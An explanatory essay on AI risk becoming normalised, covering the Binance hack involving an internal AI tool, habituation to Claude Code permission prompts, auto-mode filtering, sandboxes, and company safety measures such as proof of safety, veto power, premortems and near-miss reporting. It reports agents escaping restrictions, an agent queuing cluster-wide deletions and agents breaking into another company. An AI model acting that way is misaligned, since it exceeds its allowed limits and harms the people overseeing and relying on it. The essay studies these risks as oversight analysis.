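Hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October 2026, the largest loss of the year involving an AI tool. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports Binance's own account.

In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September they posed as executives offering a job and persuaded a second employee to download a coding exercise containing malicious code. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. Nine days later they used stolen credentials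 to run the script that began the theft.

The engineer in the Binance hack was installing a tool, and the tampered installer would have worked just as well if the tool had been a text editor. Landymore (2026) blames the hack on the habit of letting AI write software with little checking, but these facts do not support the article's headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding.

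The internal AI tool matters more, but The Block doesn't explain how the hackers used it to gain control. They may have fed it hidden instructions or used access it already had. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the tool the only new element in the attack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that he thinks the other steps, including the fake recruiter and the reuse of credentials, needed no language model. He also criticised overly broad permissions to deploy software.

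These accounts don't show that anyone at Binance knew the tool was dangerous and accepted the risk. The risk would look normalised if a security review had flagged the tool's access and managers had renewed an exception for it every quarter, but if nobody had asked what a hacker could do with the tool, Binance was unaware of the risk. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026) reports that the company afterwards rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, which is equally consistent with both explanations.

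The fake job interview is a more likely example of a risk that had become familiar. Binance says it stopped 57 attacks in 2026 that it suspected were linked to North Korea, many of which used fake interviews or malicious developer tools. Staff who have blocked dozens of such attacks may start to treat the next one as routine, or they may simply be good at blocking them. Binance also described the deception in September as more advanced than any it had seen.

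The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026) reports that from August Binance let AI agents trade on users' accounts with no built-in limit on losses. Users could set limits on their subaccounts, which left the decision to customers, some of whom would never realise they needed to make it.

### Pressing P to proceed

Many agents are designed to ask the user before acting, to guard against accidents. For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or changing a file. This protects users only if they read the request, and people easily stop reading such requests, as operators of an earlier computer-controlled machine did.

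The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied on software for protections that earlier models had also built into their hardware. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, found that the machine often stopped during treatment and displayed a short code. For many faults, the operator could resume by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". The machine required a full reset only after five such pauses.

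In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine stopped again. This happened several more times. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal treatment. In Tyler, Texas, the following March, a Therac-25 displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low. The operator, whose manual did not explain the code, pressed P and gave the patient a second overdose. He died five months later.

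The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, which were common and mostly had nothing to do with patients' safety. A therapist at another clinic counted about 40 on some days. The operator had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. She therefore had no reason to connect the malfunctions with a lethal dose. By contrast, a programmer who approves an agent's commands without reading them may know that one of them could delete his company's data.

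Laboratory and field studies have since tracked this decline in attention over days and weeks. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a 2018 paper by Anthony Vance and colleagues, reports two such experiments. In the first, people saw computer security warnings on each day of a working week while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Attention fell as the warnings recurred and recovered only partly overnight. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about what each app would be allowed to do. They heeded the warnings less and less.

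These experiments are closer to the task of approving an agent's requests than the button and hurricane studies are, because participants repeatedly saw real types of computer warning. But the warnings were brief messages about apps and websites. A programmer supervising an agent may see hundreds of requests in a day, which should make attention fade faster, but may also know far more about what each command does.

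### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 per cent and suggested that many people were clicking by reflex. A high approval rate is not enough to establish this, because if one request in a hundred is dangerous, a user who reads every word should still approve 99 per cent.

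Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything. But a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or solves the wrong problem. A better test of whether people catch risks is to show them a dangerous request and see who stops it.

A research company working for Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or stop a series of requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a session, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command, though approving it could do no harm. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time. They caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

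The decline is consistent with habituation and resembles the weaker effect of warnings on people who had already made fifty safe choices. But even fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts after years of using other software, and some may not have understood the command. They were also working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so programmers looking after their employer's database might do better.

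Users' settings show how they handle permission requests in real work. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the requests or told it to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. About half of the active users of Claude Code's text-based version had written rules to allow some commands without being asked, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

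The setting that switches off all permission requests has the word "dangerously" in its name, so people who use it have at least read a warning. Someone who turns it on for an afternoon's work in a sealed environment has made a sensible choice. If the same person leaves it on for months and moves to a live system, the risk has become normalised, because they only ever decided to accept it for a short task in a sealed environment. Anthropic's figures do not separate these two kinds of user.

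### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

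Anthropic thinks that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. If so, experienced users oversee the work more attentively because trivial requests no longer distract them. Data from the company's own staff provide some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Giving a more competent agent more freedom is justified, at least for getting the work done.

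Other figures in the study weaken the case that users were watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a harmful action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also emphasises the extra freedom more than the small rise in interruptions.

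The rise in interruptions may not mean more supervision. Users who stop approving actions one by one lose the chance to reject them, so they have to rely more on interrupting. Suppose a newcomer reviews ten actions in each turn and rejects 3 per cent of them. That newcomer will reject at least one action in about 26 per cent of turns, while experienced users interrupt in only 9 per cent. The experienced users' interruptions could still be more valuable overall if they are better chosen.

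The people compared also differ in more than experience. All had signed up since September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions within months were heavy users from the start and may have liked automation more. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

The figures do not show whether experienced users have become complacent. Anthropic could find out by repeating its test with experienced programmers who let the agent run while they watch. Their new way of working would be an improvement if they caught most of the planted commands, but the extra interruptions would be no protection if they caught fewer than people who approve each action.

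### Using AI and worrying about it

Public surveys offer another way to test whether familiarity makes AI's risks seem ordinary. If it does, concern should fall as use grows. But the research on technologies across countries suggested that when a technology is spreading fast, that growth itself raises concern.

The American trend fits the effect of rapid growth better. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, as AI first became prominent, and was 50 per cent in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 to 34 per cent. Two years without a clear fall in concern do not show normalisation, though a long plateau might be the start of it.

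Software developers became more distrustful of AI as they used it more. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84 per cent were using AI tools or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier. The share who distrusted the accuracy of the output rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Some had presumably learned from experience how often the tools were wrong.

The pattern is less clear across countries. In Pew's 2025 international survey, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. About half of adults in the United States were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 per cent in South Korea. AI is common in both countries, so the amount of use cannot explain the difference.

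Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. People in emerging economies used AI more and trusted it more than people in rich ones. This is consistent with normalisation, but people who expect AI to bring jobs and better services would also be keener to use it. In the 17 countries the researchers also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, people became less trusting of AI and more worried about it as adoption grew.

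Heavy users can be less worried about AI than other people at any one time, even while the whole population grows more worried. Enthusiasts take up a technology first, and this alone would produce a link between use and low concern. To learn whether using AI changes people's minds, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they began using it.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked about behaviour. Two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of AI. People can become more worried about AI and still use its output without checking it.

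### Prompts, defaults and permissions

The most direct remedy for ignored permission requests is to make fewer of them. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of its customers' agents' actions appeared irreversible. An agent that asked permission only before such actions would ask about once in 125 actions. People heed rare and serious warnings. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites.

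Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code uses a second AI model to let safe actions through and block dangerous ones. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six that it let through, so using both would have raised the share stopped by barely half a percentage point.

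Anthropic examined sessions from actual use that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and says that teams using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more proposed code changes.

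Auto mode also carries risks. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 real cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who trust the filter may also give their agents riskier work, since people sometimes take more risks when they are protected. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each of the agent's comments on other teams' code by hand. If most users made a similar distinction, automation would leave them more attention for the work that needs it.

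The remaining requests should explain what will happen if the user approves them. The error message "Malfunction 54" gave the Therac-25's operators no reason to stop, and many users would find no reason to stop in a long line of code either. One of Anthropic's own agents tried to shut down processes across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A request that stated this consequence would be much harder to approve without thinking than one that showed only the command. But writing such a request requires reliably predicting what the command will do, and a confident but wrong explanation could be worse than none.

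Varying the look of a warning also helps. Vance and colleagues found that people who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing lost attention more slowly than people who always saw the standard version. In the three-week phone experiment, the people who saw changing warnings also kept heeding them much more. A changing design takes little work to build, but it can irritate users, and it doesn't help people who read a request but don't understand it. It might also make fake warnings easier to pass off, because users would no longer know what a real one looks like. Changing designs seem best kept for the few requests that matter.

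Defaults affect people who never open the settings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent acts, whatever its capabilities, and most users encounter that choice as a default. Binance could have launched its trading product with a loss limit that customers had to raise deliberately. But users will work around a default that gets in their way, as the quarter of Claude Code sessions with checks bypassed suggests. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to turn off the checks altogether.

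Limited permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. A trading agent that can spend at most $500 a day will lose at most $500 a day, whatever hidden instructions it reads. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private information, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send messages out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks the theft, but a useful email assistant needs all of them.

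A sandbox restricts an agent in a similar way. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and the isolation fails once the agent needs the wider network. People also tend to loosen such limits over time, since every blocked task gives someone a reason to widen a permission and few people have a reason to narrow it again. A deployer can counter this by making temporary permissions expire, though this interrupts some work. After the accidents, the makers of the Therac-25 eventually accepted similar interruptions. They added independent hardware to cut off the beam, and when a dose-related fault stopped the machine, operators had to enter the whole treatment again instead of pressing P to continue.

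## Measures inside companies: evidence, dissent and near-miss reporting

Developers rely on procedures to decide whether an AI model is safe to release, because no device like the Therac-25's beam cut-off can decide it for them. NASA's managers followed their procedures and still launched Challenger, so Barkett and colleagues doubt that adding rules will be enough. They propose changing who has to supply the evidence, who can stop a release and what happens to objections. They report no trial of these proposals at a frontier developer, so evidence on whether the proposals work has to come from other organisations and from experiments.

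### Closed until shown to be safe

Barkett and colleagues argue that a developer repeats NASA's mistake if it releases a model in stages and moves to the next stage by default, stopping only when someone shows that the model has failed. They want each stage to begin only when there is affirmative evidence that this particular model is safe, whatever happened with earlier ones. This would stop an uneventful release from becoming a precedent for the next.

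Suppose a company's staff have been using a new agent and the company must decide whether to offer it to customers on Monday. The company will accept at most one escape from the agent's restrictions per 1,000 tasks. Testers have run 500 tasks without an escape, and the last three agents caused no trouble.

If the doubters have to prove danger, the agent is released on Monday because nobody has seen it escape, but if the product team has to prove safety, the release waits. An agent that escapes on average once in 170 tasks would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 500 without an escape, so the 500-task test hasn't shown that the rate is below the limit. The earlier agents' record doesn't help unless someone can show that the new agent resembles them. The team needs about 3,000 tasks without an escape, so it has to run about 2,500 more.

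The extra tests matter if the agent is worse than it looks. Suppose it escapes once in 500 tasks, twice the limit. It has a 37 per cent chance of passing the first test and reaching customers on Monday, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of completing 3,000 tasks without an escape. The stricter rule can also delay good agents. An agent that escapes once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of escaping at least once in 3,000 tasks. The team would then need to run about 1,700 more tasks without a second escape.

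A company can't establish the risk of human extinction by counting tasks, so it has to make a safety case. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual arguments. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument is the simplest, but it weakens as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A strict burden of proof could therefore keep some models closed indefinitely. That would be right if the danger is large enough, but a company under commercial pressure may prefer to lower the standard of proof.

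In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety at each capability threshold. For the most capable models, it commits to this itself only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors. It went further in November, when it raised the standards it must meet before training its next frontier model and postponed the start of that training from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

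Anthropic's six-week delay was a precaution, and no incident at the company had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay could go on "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Training therefore depends on evidence, but Anthropic decides what evidence is sufficient. The January decision will be easier to judge if the company says what it has shown by then that it could not show in November.

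A rule like this can become a formality once teams learn how to pass it. If an agent escapes on average once in 500 tasks, a team that runs the 500-task test five times has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one run with no escapes, which it can then report as the result. Reviewers can prevent this by counting every run and setting the limit before they see any results. They should also check how often the rule has held back a model. If it never has, either every model was safe or the reviewers are approving models by default.

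### The power to stop a release

At NASA, safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report through a separate structure and to have the authority to halt a release. The managers responsible for shipping could not overrule them. This addresses production pressure, because the person judging whether a defect is tolerable would no longer have to explain a missed deadline.

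NASA tried something similar after the loss of Columbia. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety formally voted against the next shuttle flight because foam might break off the fuel tank again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely, which is weak evidence that he was right. The two officials could not stop the launch, but their votes meant that Griffin had to give a reason for going ahead, which nobody had been required to do for the O-rings by the end of 1985.

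Few AI companies had written such a role into their safety frameworks by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks and found that only Anthropic documented a position resembling an executive risk officer. Seven of the frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Companies had more to gain from copying one another in governance than in any other area. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75 per cent.

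At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on developing and deploying models. Under the company's policy, this officer and the chief executive, who is also responsible for running the business, make the final decision on each risk report and the resulting plans, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither body has to approve the decision first, except where the case rests heavily on marginal risk.

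OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which in 2024 gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident. A board committee is further from the product teams than an executive is, but it depends on others to tell it what is happening. The power to delay releases would not have helped with the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Authority to halt also has to cover tests and internal use, as OpenAI's later rule on pausing after serious alerts does.

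A safety officer who has never stopped anything may learn which objections colleagues will tolerate and raise only those. Product teams may also check less because they expect the safety team to catch their mistakes. An organisation chart would not show either problem, so a board would need to ask for examples of what the officer had refused and what happened next.

### Objections that require a reply

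In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels and their superiors overruled them through the proper processes. The paper recommends that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing, and pass them to someone outside the management chain that wants to release the product. This is meant to keep warnings from being weakened or lost as they move up the hierarchy, as happened to Thiokol's remarks about cold.

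When someone objects in writing, a manager should have to reply with reasons. After Boisjoly's memorandum, Thiokol set up a task force, but no manager had to explain to him why flights should continue in the meantime. In a useful reply, a manager would have stated what evidence made the next launch acceptable and what further damage would change that judgement.

The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring received a reply about the schedule that contained no claim about the hazard. A board member who read the warning and the reply together would have seen this immediately.

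Anthropic has adopted part of this procedure. It asks staff to comment on each risk report, particularly on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and sends the comments to the chief executive, the board and the trust. It does not promise to answer them. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company must investigate, and the board gets a quarterly update. The policy forbids retaliation, and Anthropic may not use a non-disparagement clause to stop employees raising safety concerns in public.

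AIWI analysed an earlier version of the reporting procedure and pointed out that it covers only breaches of the safety policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic expanded the channels in early 2026 and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But a risk can become normal without anyone breaking a rule. An engineer who thinks the company is creating danger while following its policy has no breach to report and would have to rely on the comments.

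Direct evidence that written replies change decisions is hard to find, and the procedure could easily become a formality. If every reply reads "risk noted and accepted", the replies are just a new kind of waiver. The procedure also depends on staff believing that it is safe to object, which will be difficult at OpenAI while safety researchers it dismissed say their former colleagues are afraid to speak up.

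### Assuming that the project has failed

A premortem makes it easier for people to voice doubts about a plan. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes it as an exercise for a team that is about to start work. The leader explains the plan, then asks everyone to assume that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down possible reasons alone, including any they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

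Barkett and colleagues want developers to imagine, before deployment, that their system has caused a disaster, and to reconstruct the decisions that led to it as well as the technical fault. A team might suppose that its agent has emptied customers' bank accounts, then ask which approvals made that possible and what the people who gave them were assuming. The exercise counters the confidence that comes from past success because the team starts by assuming a failure.

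Experimental support for premortems is modest. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, notes that the 1989 experiment behind this figure counted the reasons people gave but did not assess their quality. The review also describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. But when the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

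In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found that confidence fell among 53 students judging a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, doing the exercise in a group made no significant difference. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce a related earlier finding that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly.

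Lower confidence is useful only if it leads to better plans. *The premortem* also describes the best evidence that it can, an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams, and proposed better changes. The premortem teams also found more of the severe, hard-to-predict problems that the people in the real case had missed. In separate field exercises, army cadets who used a premortem committed fewer fouls than cadets who used the standard planning method, and took no longer.

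Identifying risks does not always lead people to act on them. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) tracks ten teams through a year-long project. On average, each team listed about 18 reasons the project might fail and 17 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, yet few teams simplified their game. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made them less confident but no more likely to act to improve their results. It also made them more likely to blame failure on luck and other things outside their control.

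An AI team might similarly blame its imagined disaster on hackers or a reckless competitor. The rise in confidence after people propose solutions is also worrying, because a team that has listed twenty dangers and twenty fixes may feel that it has dealt with the dangers before anyone has built any of the fixes. A developer can guard against this by delaying the next release stage until someone has tested each important fix or explained in writing why the release can go ahead without it.

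Premortems can remain useful after years of use. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American government nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and judged that they had greatly improved teams' ability to find risks. However, the contractors were assessing their own practice. Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis* mentions that Klein has since co-written a paper on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street.

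### Noticing a near miss

All of these measures depend on staff recognising near misses. If staff record a lucky escape as a success, the company will have no objection to answer and no evidence against opening the next stage. People tend to judge an event by its outcome, so the most useful question is what makes them consider how close it came to disaster.

Robin Dillon, Peter Madsen and colleagues studied NASA's records of anomalies on uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that staff recognised more near misses when NASA's leaders emphasised the importance of the project, or safety over goals such as efficiency. The researchers' explanation is that a climate of safety makes people pay attention to the process behind an apparently successful result.

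The records support this but cannot prove it. They contain only reported anomalies, so a rise in reports could mean that more went wrong. An important mission may also have more staff and better instruments for finding faults. Experiments avoid these problems because the researchers decide who receives which message. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with business students and with NASA managers and contractors. Subtle cues about accountability, the project's significance or avoiding risk made both groups examine near misses more critically.

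This is encouraging because the intervention is very easy to carry out. A manager could open each incident review at an AI company by reminding everyone what the model will be used for and asking how the incident could have ended. But the studies didn't test how people react to hearing such a message every week for three years, and a fixed reminder will probably have less effect as people get used to it. Madsen also says that leaders have to back up their words, because employees are quick to see what managers really value. Talking about safety will achieve little, for example, if the next person who delays a test gets a bad review.

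People also become less able to recognise and record anomalies as similar near misses recur, according to Dillon, who notes that only an occasional large failure restored attention in the shuttle programme. If AI developers follow the same pattern, the vigilance that followed the Hugging Face incident will decline unless something other than a new disaster maintains it.

### Accountable pilots and confidential reports

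The NASA experiments suggest that making people feel accountable helps them learn, but research on pilots suggests the opposite. After a dangerous incident, a pilot learns by thinking about how acting differently would have reduced the danger. Researchers studied novice pilots in flight simulators and real pilots' accounts of dangerous incidents from a NASA database. Pilots who were accountable to supervisors in an organisation had fewer of these self-critical thoughts and so drew fewer lessons.

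The two findings may be compatible. People have a reason to examine a project closely if they expect to justify their judgement about it, but when they expect a boss to judge their own mistake, they have a reason to blame the weather. If so, the on-call staff who advised OpenAI on 27 June that the run did not need to stop are in the same position as the pilots, and a review by their managers is a poor way to find out what they were thinking.

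Aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the reporting system, but NASA runs it, because pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report for details before they remove the name. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this does not cover crimes or accidents.

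This gives pilots one less reason to defend themselves, and it lets other companies learn from the mistake. But the protection is incomplete. The pilots' accounts in the study came from the same confidential system, so accountability to an employer seems to affect how people think about an incident even when the employer will not see the report. No one can say how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

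Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. Developers can already count many of their agents' escapes by searching logs, as Anthropic did after July, and logs are better for estimating rates than voluntary reports, which depend on who chooses to report. Confidential reports would help most in explaining things that logs can't, such as why an engineer saw an alert and let the run continue. These reports will be harder to keep confidential than in aviation, because only a handful of people may have been on duty during a particular test, and their managers will be able to tell who wrote the report even without a name. Combining reports from several companies and delaying publication would offer more protection.

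Near-miss reporting becomes an empty routine when reports lead to no visible change. Publishing what changed because of a report would give people a reason to keep reporting.

### Too many anomalies

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the staff at Three Mile Island could not treat every fault as a crisis, yet they ask AI developers to investigate anomalous model behaviour systematically rather than fit it into an existing category of risk. If a test programme produces 1,000 alerts a week and each takes half an hour to investigate, a company needs more than twelve people working on them full-time. Nearly all the alerts would turn out to be harmless, which would teach the investigators to ignore later ones.

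Research on high-reliability organisations offers a partial answer. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that could easily have had disasters but very rarely did, including American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later identified habits these organisations share. Staff treat a small error as a possible symptom of a wider problem and report it promptly. They resist simple explanations, keep a close watch on current operations and prepare to recover from errors they fail to prevent. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank.

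Reporting an error takes a minute, and only a few errors need to stop the work. When a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in, his superiors sent the airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found it. His report badly disrupted the day's schedule, but the next day everyone aboard saw his superiors commend him at a ceremony for reporting his own mistake.

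An AI company could record every alert automatically, name a few kinds that always stop a run, and investigate a random sample of the rest in depth. Unauthorised contact between agents could have been one of the kinds that stop a run. The sample would test whether the alerts that staff call harmless are in fact harmless. If one in twenty of those alerts were serious, a sample of twenty would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a month of weekly samples would almost certainly reveal the problem.

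Charles Perrow, the sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, doubted that good habits could be enough. He thought some accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene, because nobody could foresee the combination of faults. The studies of reliable organisations also chose places that had succeeded, which gives them the opposite bias to studies of disasters. Other organisations may have had the same habits and failed.

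Frontier developers also lack some of the conditions that make these habits easier to keep. A carrier crew launches and lands similar aircraft many times a day and learns within seconds whether each landing worked. A developer's models change every few months, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into another company. The carrier's method of reporting everything and stopping for a few things still seems worth copying, but a developer would have to revise its list of reasons to stop with each new model, because the next dangerous anomaly may not resemble any on the list.

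## Measures from outside: shared limits, independent investigation and law

An engineer who has closed hundreds of harmless alerts is badly placed to recognise a dangerous one. An outside reviewer has not been through those false alarms and loses nothing if a release is delayed. The reviewer is somewhat like the people in the two-button experiments who read the warning before their first press, though those experiments did not involve AI.

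Outsiders can also lose this advantage. The Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing's employees for much of its analysis of the 737 MAX, so it saw the aircraft largely as Boeing did. Working closely with a firm can have the same effect. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its examiners had missed the risks behind the financial crisis. He found that they had deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks, with regulators coming to see things as the regulated firm did.

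### Limits on speed and limits on ability

A limit fixed in advance depends less on anyone staying alert. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for limiting AI. The first was that models had become better at helping to build their successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

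He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Developers in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The agreement between developers needs government support because competitors who jointly hold back products may break antitrust law.

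In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess risks before they train or internally deploy an advanced model, submit it to independent tests, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a model it judged unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend that wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's own version of the wait lasts 14 days and exempts safety work.

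Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit how capable a model may become. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he proposes to measure capability by how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a body of text it was not trained on. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions.

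On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the right token probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be.

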